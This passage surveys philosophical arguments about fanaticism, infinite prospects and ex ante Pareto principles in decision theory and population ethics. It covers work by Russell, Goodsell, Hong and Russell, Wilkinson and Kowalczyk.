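Background Independence is consistent with Stochastic Dominance, because a ranking that places X above Y only when X stochastically dominates Y can satisfy both. Adding 1,000 distant lives to every outcome of both prospects shifts all the totals equally, so it doesn't change whether one prospect dominates the other. The argument doesn't use Anteriority, since it doesn't involve the chances of particular people.

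The objection that does apply is to Negative Reflection. Wilkinson's published paper cites neither Goodsell nor Russell, so it doesn't answer this objection.

### Lin's ticket

The trouble with Negative Reflection is easiest to see in an example involving money. In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) imagine Lin, who values each extra dollar as much as the last. She follows expected value when a gamble has finitely many outcomes, and she always respects dominance. How much should she bid for a St Petersburg ticket?

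If the game stopped after n tosses, the ticket would be worth n dollars to Lin. The full game dominates every shortened version, so it is worth more than any finite sum. It isn't worth an infinite sum either. If she had something worth more than every finite amount, such as true love, she would certainly lose by swapping it for a ticket that can only pay a finite prize. So the ticket has no fair price, in money or anything else.

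Lin wins the ticket cheaply, then sees that someone in Long Beach is advertising a trade: $100 plus another St Petersburg ticket, based on a different coin, for hers. The trade is worth the $50 ride to her, so she goes. When she arrives, she learns that the other ticket has paid $16. Her own unresolved ticket is worth more than $116 to her, so she goes home without trading, $50 poorer. She would have refused the trade whatever the other ticket had paid, and could have known this before she left.

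Lin violates the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Under this principle, one option is better than another overall if it is at least as good given every possible answer to a question, and better given some answer. The question may have infinitely many possible answers, as long as each has a positive probability. Lin prefers the other ticket given any result for her own, and prefers her own given any result for the other. The principle would therefore require her to prefer each ticket to the other.

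Leonard Savage's original Sure Thing Principle covers only questions with finitely many answers. Russell and Isaacs argue that the usual reasons for accepting it support the version for countably many answers equally well. People who violate either principle can choose a strategy that was certain to do worse than another. They can also have reason to ignore advice from a friend who shares their values and knows more than they do.

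Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued that rationality doesn't always forbid dominated choices in infinite cases. This is plausible in some puzzles, because every available strategy is dominated by another. But Lin could have chosen to stay at home, which no other option dominated.

### Reflection against fanaticism

Russell shows that anyone who accepts fanaticism and Stochastic Dominance is in a position like Lin's. Let x₁ be an outcome with no value. By fanaticism, there is an outcome x₂ so good that a 1/4 chance of it is better than x₁ for certain, an outcome x₃ so good that a 1/8 chance of it is better than x₂ for certain, and so on. Prospects X and Y both have these outcomes as prizes, but each depends on its own coin, which is tossed until it lands heads.

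| Tosses needed | 1 | 2 | 3 | ... |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | ... |
| X (coin A) | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | ... |
| Y (coin B) | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | ... |

X is better than every prize in the table because it includes a large enough chance of the next prize up. Y is better than X by Stochastic Dominance. But if you learn how coin B landed, Y becomes one particular prize, which is worse than X. By Negative Reflection, Y can't be better than X before you learn the result if it would not be better whichever way the coin landed, so the two principles conflict here.

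The premises of the Indology argument therefore contradict one another. Together they imply fanaticism, but two of them, Stochastic Dominance and Negative Reflection, imply that fanaticism is false. The charge of irrationality also applies to the fanatic. Suppose the record of coin B is on an unread tablet in the Indus Valley. A fanatic must prefer Y today, knowing that they would prefer X after reading the tablet, whatever the result.

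The fanatic's case is more exotic than the denier's, since it involves gambles that are better than any of their possible prizes. The background in the earlier example has a finite expectation, so one could restrict Negative Reflection to prospects with finite expectations. Totalists who maximise expected value obey the restricted principle, because the overall expectation is an average of the expectations given each answer. But the restricted principle has the same weakness as Simple Separability, since the restriction is hard to justify to anyone who isn't already a fanatic.

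Deniers of fanaticism who maximise the expectation of a bounded utility fully obey Negative Reflection. The Indology argument doesn't work against them because they reject either Background Independence or Compensation.

Negative Reflection also conflicts with Stochastic Dominance in cases with no infinities, if some outcomes are incomparable. Suppose neither a wilderness hike nor a one-person show is better than the other, and adding a free sticker to either doesn't change this. Prospect P gives the hike with a sticker on heads and the show on tails. Prospect Q gives the show on heads and the plain hike on tails. P is better by Stochastic Dominance, since it offers the same chances plus a sticker. But P is not better than Q given heads, nor is it better given tails. Positive Reflection, which concerns "at least as good" instead of "not better", avoids this problem but also rules out fanaticism.

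This matters for Tarsney, who argues that Stochastic Dominance is the only principle for ranking prospects. On that view, a long shot and a safe option are often incomparable. After excavating the Indus Valley, the denier would then have no ranking, rather than one that favours the safe option. Losing a ranking seems less irrational than knowing in advance that you will reverse it.

### Russell's repaired argument

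Russell next tries Savage's finite principle in place of Reflection. It says that if two prospects are equally good given that some event doesn't happen, they compare overall as they do given that it happens. This principle is consistent with fanaticism. It can't simply replace Negative Reflection in Wilkinson's argument, because the background there has infinitely many possible values, so Russell's new argument uses the shape of the utility function instead.

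Suppose an outcome with n happy lives has value n and utility −1/2^n. Utility then rises towards 0 without reaching it, so fanaticism about good outcomes is false. Background Independence still holds, because adding k distant lives divides every expected utility by 2^k, which preserves the ranking. The same function causes problems when extended to bad outcomes.

| Value | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
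|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | −8 | −4 | −2 | −1 | −1/2 | −1/4 | −1/8 |

Utility now has no lower limit. An outcome of value −20 has a utility of about −1.05 million, so a one-in-a-million chance of it is worse than an outcome of value −1 for certain. This is negative fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of a sufficiently terrible outcome is worse than a lesser evil for certain.

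Russell proves that the problem is general. Besides the finite Sure Thing Principle, Stochastic Dominance and Background Independence, the proof relies on Compensation for both gains and losses. It also relies on Simple Comparability, which says that a fair coin toss between a good and a bad outcome is good, bad or neutral. Together these premises imply that positive or negative fanaticism is true, but they don't determine which.

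Tarsney's view avoids the argument by rejecting Simple Comparability. Theories that permit risk aversion or ignore tiny probabilities violate the Sure Thing Principle. Russell also thinks it looks unprincipled to accept the Sure Thing Principle but reject Reflection, when such similar arguments support both.

### Goodsell's defence of unbounded utility

Goodsell's *Unbounded Utility* (2023) defends a theory that does this. Utility measures how much a chance of an outcome contributes to the value of a prospect. For example, an outcome has utility 2 if a 50% chance of it, with utility 0 otherwise, is as good as utility 1 for certain. In Goodsell's theory, every outcome has a finite utility, but there is no limit on how high or low utilities can go. The theory therefore implies fanaticism about both good and bad outcomes.

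Goodsell admits that the conflict between Anteriority and Dominance puts some pressure on this view. Ex Ante Pareto, on which a prospect that is better for everyone is better overall, has featured in arguments for unbounded utility, and it implies Anteriority. The dissertation therefore relies on other arguments, including one adapted from the philosopher Vann McGee. Suppose there is a ceiling on the utility that happy lives can contribute, and n happy lives come very close to it. Now compare two prospects:

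| Chance | 1/2 | 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | one happy person, who gets an extra chocolate bar | of 100n babies, n survive and have happy lives |
| No Chocolate | one happy person | all 100n survive and have happy lives |

If n is large enough, the other 99n lives add less utility than the chocolate bar. Chocolate then has the higher expected utility, which Goodsell finds ridiculous. Each prospect has only two possible outcomes, so one can't dismiss this judgement as a confusion about infinity. A defender of the ceiling has to say that saving 99n people is a trivial benefit if n others are already safe.

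Goodsell keeps Stochastic Dominance, the finite Sure Thing Principle, transitivity, and the claim that any two prospects are comparable, and so has to reject the Countable Sure Thing Principle. For example, one St Petersburg game might start from the first toss of a coin, while another ignores the first toss and starts from the second. They offer the same chances of the same prizes, so they are equally good. But given that the coin takes n more tosses after the first to land tails, the second game pays 2^n for certain, while the first pays either 2 or 2^(n+1) with equal probability, for an average of 2^n + 1. The first game is better whatever n is, so the Countable Sure Thing Principle would make it better overall.

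Giving up this principle is enough to avoid the contradiction. Goodsell proves that the remaining principles are consistent by constructing a ranking that satisfies them. The ranking caps all gains at some number t and all losses at −t, which gives every prospect a finite expectation. One prospect then ranks at least as high as another if its capped expectation is at least as great for every sufficiently high cap. With a cap of 1,024, for instance, the ordinary St Petersburg prospect has a capped expectation of 11. Adding 1 to every prize raises this to just under 12, so the improved version correctly ranks higher.

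This ranking satisfies the axioms. If a prospect has finitely many outcomes, a high enough cap changes nothing, so the ranking agrees with ordinary expected utility. Capping preserves Stochastic Dominance, and it preserves the Sure Thing Principle because the capped expectation of a mixture is the average of the capped expectations of its parts. Comparisons are left unsettled only when two prospects keep overtaking each other as the cap rises. Goodsell settles all of these at once with an ultrafilter, a standard device from set theory.

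The proof shows that the axioms are consistent, but someone who follows them would still make Lin's wasted trip. Goodsell admits that this is surprising and suggests it may be another oddity of reasoning about the infinite.

The axioms also leave open some comparisons that seem settled. A prospect that pays n with probability 1/2^n has an expected utility of 2, but the capped ranking places it below getting 2 for certain. Goodsell therefore doubts that we should accept expected utility theory for prospects with infinitely many outcomes, since the natural argument for it uses the Countable Sure Thing Principle. This doubt also weakens the case for restricting Negative Reflection to prospects with finite expectations, because that case assumed that expected value is a reliable guide to them.

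Goodsell considers a principle called Shift Invariance, on which adding the same amount of utility to every outcome of two prospects never changes their ranking. For a totalist who equates utility with total value, this amounts to Background Independence. Shift Invariance doesn't follow from the axioms, but it is consistent with them, so a fanatic can keep every premise of Wilkinson's argument except Negative Reflection.

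In the chapter "Adding Lotteries", Goodsell considers a rival approach from Seidenfeld and colleagues. They hold that if two prospects are equally good, gaining one and losing the other makes no difference. Goodsell finds a stronger version of this principle, Addition Invariance, attractive because it unifies several principles that would otherwise need separate axioms.

But Ann and Bob's gambles show that this approach conflicts with the claim that prospects offering the same chances are equally good. If you swap their two gambles in (I) for their two in (II), each swap should make no difference, yet together they give you a certain profit of 2. Goodsell concludes that the elegance of Addition Invariance probably doesn't justify denying that such games are equally good.

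## Hong and Russell's extension to infinite populations

Goodsell's proof involves infinitely many possible people, but only finitely many exist in any outcome. Hong and Russell consider worlds that certainly contain infinitely many people, as ours may if space is infinite. The same people exist whatever happens, so we can ask which prospect is better for each of them. Ex Ante Pareto, a more familiar principle, can therefore replace Anteriority. In its weak form, a prospect that is at least as good for every individual is at least as good overall. Statewise Dominance, which is less demanding than Stochastic Dominance, is then enough for a contradiction.

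The opening example is a hotel with a guest in each of infinitely many numbered rooms. In one plan, all the guests share the result of a single St Petersburg game, so if the coin takes k tosses, each of them gets 2^k units of happiness. In the other plan, the guest in room n gets 2^n units for certain. Every guest has an infinite expectation under the first plan and a finite one under the second, so the first seems better for everybody. But if the coin takes three tosses, the first plan gives everyone 8 units, while the second gives two guests less than that and infinitely many guests at least 8 units more. The second plan does better in a similar way however many tosses the coin takes.

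This story, the Social St Petersburg Paradox, assumes that guests should maximise expected happiness, that we can add up gains and losses across people, and that there is no limit to how happy one guest can be. The next story needs none of these.

### Two Teams

The new guests belong to a Red Team and a Blue Team. Each team consists of infinitely many cohorts. Cohort n has 2^(n²) members, so the first four cohorts have 2, 16, 512 and 65,536 people. The only prize is a cake, which is equally good for everyone.

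In One Team Wins, a coin toss picks a team. A second coin is then tossed until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on flip n, everyone in cohort n of the chosen team gets a cake. In Both Teams Can Win, the team coin has no effect. Nobody gets a cake if the second coin lands heads on flip 1, but if its first heads comes on flip n + 1, everyone in cohort n of both teams gets one.

In One Team Wins, a member of Red's first cohort wins if the team coin picks Red and the first flip lands heads, which has a 1/4 chance. In Both Teams Can Win, they win if the first heads comes on flip 2, which also has a 1/4 chance. In either game, the chance is 1/8 for cohort 2 and 1/2^(n+1) for cohort n. The games are therefore equally good for each person, so by Ex Ante Pareto they are equally good overall.

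| First heads on flip | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | ... |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | ... |
| Cakes in One Team Wins | 2 | 16 | 512 | 65,536 | ... |
| Cakes in Both Teams Can Win | 0 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 16 + 16 = 32 | 512 + 512 = 1,024 | ... |

One Team Wins hands out more cakes in every state, so by Statewise Dominance it is better.

The cohorts have to grow quickly for this to work. Tripling in size would be enough, but if they only doubled, the two games would yield equally many cakes whenever the first flip landed tails.

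Each team also needs infinitely many cohorts. If each had only three, a first heads on flip 4 would produce no cakes in One Team Wins and 1,024 in Both Teams Can Win. Both games would have an expectation of 69 cakes, and neither would be better in every state. With infinitely many cohorts, there is always a larger one to keep One Team Wins ahead.

### The general theorem

Hong and Russell go on to drop the assumption that only the number of cakes matters. They give each person a baseline, which they imagine as a pretty good life, and they don't assume that we can measure different people's good on a common scale. Two weak premises about trade-offs replace the cakes:

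- **Interpersonal Compensation.** Take any distribution of goods to a finite group, with everyone else at their baseline. Some distribution of goods to a separate finite group is better overall.
- **Stochastic Compensation.** Take any good that a person would get in one event. If a second event is at least as likely, there is some good such that getting it in the second event is at least as good for that person.

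The theorem states that these two premises, weak Ex Ante Pareto and Statewise Dominance can't all be true.

The proof builds two games round by round. By Interpersonal Compensation, a finite red group and a separate finite blue group can each receive prizes that improve on everyone's baseline. In the first game, the team coin decides which group gets its prizes. In the second game, both groups get prizes one flip later, and each person is as likely to get a prize as in the first game. By Stochastic Compensation, we can make those later prizes large enough that nobody is worse off in prospect. By Interpersonal Compensation, we can then find new red and blue groups whose prizes in the first game are better than all the delayed prizes combined. If we repeat this forever, the first game is better in every state, but the second is at least as good for every person.

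Interpersonal Compensation is a much weaker requirement than adding up welfare. T. M. Scanlon imagined an electrician who suffers terrible shocks so that a broadcast can continue for a huge audience. If we add up welfare, a large enough audience justifies the shocks. Interpersonal Compensation doesn't imply this, and it is compatible with the view that a loss to the electrician is worth it only if many others avoid much worse losses. Prioritarians and people who care about equality can both accept the principle.

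Appealing to risk aversion does not avoid the problem, because Stochastic Compensation requires only that a larger chance of a good be at least as good as a smaller chance of the same good, and people who dislike risk can accept that. In Two Teams, the two games give each person the same chance of the same cake, so no attitude to risk gives anyone a reason to prefer either game.

Most ways of discounting small probabilities also satisfy the premise. Someone who treats every chance below one in a million as zero will consider two such chances of a cake equally good, which the premise allows. Beckstead and Thomas describe a subtler version that treats these chances as infinitesimal, and it satisfies the premise too.

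Rounding small probabilities down to zero brings Ex Ante Pareto into conflict with Statewise Dominance even when nothing is infinite. Suppose a million people each hold one ticket in a lottery for a cake, and we count a one-in-a-million chance as nothing. The lottery is then no better for anyone than getting nothing, so by Ex Ante Pareto it is no better overall. But somebody is certain to get a cake, so by Statewise Dominance it is better.

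### What each way out costs

Frank Arntzenius and Nick Bostrom have proposed views that violate Statewise Dominance. Roughly, these views compare prospects by their expected value for each person. Wilkinson (2020) tests this approach in *Infinite aggregation and risk*, using the example of a new energy source that brings temporary benefits and permanent pollution. The longer it takes to start working, the more people it benefits.

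| Chance | Person 1 | Persons 2–3 (each) | Persons 4–7 (each) | Persons 8–15 (each) | ... |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | −1/2 | −1/4 | −1/8 | ... |
| 1/4 | 0 | 2 | −1/4 | −1/8 | ... |
| 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1/8 | ... |
| ... | ... | ... | ... | ... | ... |
| Expected value | 1 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/64 | ... |

The energy source gives everyone positive expected value, so the approach favours it. But once the fuel runs out, each of the infinitely many later groups loses 1 unit in total. Every possible outcome therefore combines a finite gain with an infinite loss, so the energy source is certain to make the world worse.

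Wilkinson also shows that the approach's verdict can change when every outcome is replaced by an equally good one. In the top row, the first person's gain of 2 exactly offsets the losses of the next six people, so the outcome is as good as one in which all seven get 0. After similar changes to every row, nobody has a positive expectation, and the verdict is against the energy source. Hong and Russell agree that violating Statewise Dominance is devastating and don't pursue this approach.

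Giving up Stochastic Compensation requires treating equally likely events differently. One such view sorts possibilities by how many flips they take and ignores those that take too many. Suppose the limit is 20 flips. A person in cohort 20 has about a one-in-two-million chance of a cake in either game. One Team Wins would give them the cake on flip 20, but Both Teams Can Win would give it to them on flip 21, which is past the limit. On this view, One Team Wins is therefore better for them, and the conflict with Ex Ante Pareto disappears.

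The view has worse consequences if we change the second game so that everyone gets a hundred cakes whenever the first 20 flips all land tails. The person in cohort 20 now has twice the chance of getting a hundred times as much cake, but on this view, One Team Wins is still better for them. That is hard to accept as a claim about what is good for this person.

Rejecting Interpersonal Compensation affects comparisons that involve no risk. If swapping two people's fortunes never mattered, we could always make up for one person's loss by giving the same good to somebody else, so those who reject the premise must hold that such swaps can matter. Social discounting, which many economists advocate, allows this by giving people unequal weights that add up to a finite number. Suppose the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and each person's utility lies between 0 and 1. Raising the first person's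 utility by 0.01 then outweighs raising everybody after the tenth person from 0 to 1, because those infinitely many people have a combined weight of less than 0.001.

The alternative is that swapping people's fortunes makes the outcomes incomparable. On the pure Paretian view, one outcome is at least as good as another only if it is at least as good for every person. This treats people alike, but it implies that rescuing a drowning child doesn't make the world better if the rescuer's shoes get muddy. Hong and Russell show that there is little room between these two extremes. If we reject Interpersonal Compensation even for cakes and still treat everyone symmetrically, there is some number of people whose losses no gains to others can outweigh. *Infinite ethics and the limits of impartiality* reaches a similar dilemma in the tradition of Harsanyi, concluding that a rational person who wants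 only what is best for each of infinitely many people must care about some more than others.

The remaining option is to give up Ex Ante Pareto, as Wilkinson's own method does. It adds up the differences between each possible outcome and a common baseline, then takes the expectation of those sums. The energy source scores negative infinity and doing nothing scores 0, so doing nothing is better overall even though it gives everybody a worse expectation. Hong and Russell count this among the views on which outcomes for individuals matter but risks to individuals don't, though they note that Wilkinson doesn't prove that the underlying principles are consistent.

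Rejecting this Pareto principle is harder than some familiar objections to such principles suggest. For example, unanimous preferences can be a poor guide when people disagree about the probabilities, but this principle concerns what is better for people, judged by a single set of probabilities. Someone who rejects it must say that a prospect can impose a smaller risk of harm on every person and still be worse overall. They then need some way to tell when reducing people's risks is an improvement.

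### Comparison with Goodsell's theorem

In Two Teams, everyone exists in both games and has the same chance of the same cake, so we need only Anteriority, not the full strength of Ex Ante Pareto, to conclude that the games are equally good. Pareto matters for the general theorem, where the delayed prizes may differ from the original ones and we know only that they are at least as good for the recipients.

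Using Statewise Dominance also makes the argument less dependent on a disputed assumption. One step in Goodsell's proof requires that overall prospects with the same probabilities of the same outcomes be equally good, which Seidenfeld and colleagues deny. Two Teams needs this assumption only for each person's simple chance of a cake. One Team Wins is the better game overall because it is better in every state.

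Replacing the cakes in Two Teams with lives would make it resemble Goodsell's case. If the baseline is never existing, each outcome contains only finitely many people. But Hong and Russell warn that Ex Ante Pareto and Interpersonal Compensation would have to be reinterpreted and "have quite different statuses" across different populations. Ex Ante Pareto would need an account of whether a chance of existing is good for a person. Interpersonal Compensation would become a claim about creating people, and someone can accept trade-offs between existing people without believing that new lives make the world better. Goodsell avoids the issue about Pareto because Anteriority applies only when each person's chance of existing is the same in both prospects.

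Kowalczyk describes a case that avoids these questions. The population will be 2, 4, 8, ... people, with probabilities 1/3, 2/9, 4/27, .... You can save either the first half of whoever exists or the second half. Your choice doesn't affect who exists or how many people live long lives. But saving the first half gives every possible person a greater chance of a long life, because the first person is always in the first half, and anyone in the second half of one population is in the first half of every larger one. The conflict therefore doesn't depend on comparing existence with nonexistence, or on any world being infinite.

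### Kowalczyk's defence of fanaticism about rescues

This case threatens Kowalczyk's own argument for fanaticism, which relies on individuals' chances. Suppose you can either save one person on a small island for certain or try to save four people on a large island, with a 1/3 chance of success. You don't know who is on which island, and each of the five people is equally likely to be the one on the small island. Each person then has a 3/15 chance of rescue if you go to the small island and a 4/15 chance if you go to the large one. According to the Greater-Chance Principle, a rescue is better if it gives everyone affected a greater chance of being saved, so you should go to the large island.

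It shouldn't matter who is on which island, so the large island is also the better choice when you know who is where. The same reasoning applies whenever the large island offers more rescues in expectation. If enough people are there, a tiny chance of reaching it is better than certainly saving everyone on the small island.

The Greater-Chance Principle fails if an endless row of people is in danger. One option saves the first person with probability 1/3, the first two with probability 2/9, the first four with probability 4/27, and so on. The other saves the same numbers of people with the same probabilities, but skips the first person and saves the second, or the third and fourth, or the fifth through eighth, and so on.

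| Chance of being saved | First person | Second | Next two | Next four | ... |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First option | 1 | 2/3 | 4/9 | 8/27 | ... |
| Second option | 0 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/27 | ... |

Everyone has a better chance under the first option, but if it doesn't matter who is saved, the two options are equally good. Kowalczyk notes that Goodsell, Wilkinson, and Russell (2022, in *Problems for Impartiality*) independently developed similar puzzles. Hong and Russell credit Kowalczyk's unpublished *Risk times infinity* with an independent argument very similar to Two Teams.

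One could restrict either the Greater-Chance Principle or the principle that options with equally good outcomes in every state are equally good. Kowalczyk grants that choosing between these restrictions looks arbitrary, and suggests that our concept of betterness doesn't settle which is correct. He compares this to extending "more numerous" to infinite sets. Some extensions imply that there are more whole numbers than squares, others that there are equally many, and perhaps no fact decides between them. If every acceptable way of extending "better" to infinite cases agrees about rescues with finitely many people, fanaticism about those rescues is true whichever extension we use.

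This defence works only if several extensions are equally acceptable. Kowalczyk's examples are one view that adds up differences in people's expected welfare and another that takes the expectation of total differences in welfare. The first favours Wilkinson's energy source, even though it is certain to make things worse. Anyone who finds that unacceptable can say that the second view is correct and that the Greater-Chance Principle should be restricted. Fanaticism about finite rescues would still hold on that view, but its defender would again have to explain why the principle should be trusted in finite cases.

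### Other work that uses the result

In the forum essay *Utilitarianism is irrational or self-undermining*, Michael St Jules accepts Goodsell's theorem and uses it to argue more broadly against utilitarianism. Utilitarians often support their view with impartiality and a principle like Anteriority or Separability. A ceiling on utility avoids some of the problems with infinite expectations, but utilitarians who adopt one can't combine impartiality with either principle. St Jules thinks there is little reason to be a utilitarian without these principles.

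That may be too pessimistic about the formal arguments, since McCarthy and colleagues need only Finite Anteriority. St Jules's challenge is stronger against utilitarians whose reason for accepting Finite Anteriority also supports the unrestricted principle.

PhilPapers lists seven works that cite Goodsell's paper, including *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, Petra Kosonen's *Probability discounting and money pumps*, and Calvin Baker's *Expected choiceworthiness and fanaticism*, all published in 2024.

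Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that prospects with no well-defined expectation arise in real decisions. Our evidence plausibly supports a probability distribution for the value of the future on which expected value theory never ranks one option above another. Several proposed extensions of the theory can't evaluate this distribution either, but Wilkinson finds a stronger one that can. Such an extension might allow impartial, additive and risk-neutral theories to rank options by their effects on the future. It could not save unrestricted Anteriority, because Goodsell's proof applies to any ranking that satisfies its other premises, however the ranking handles infinite expectations.
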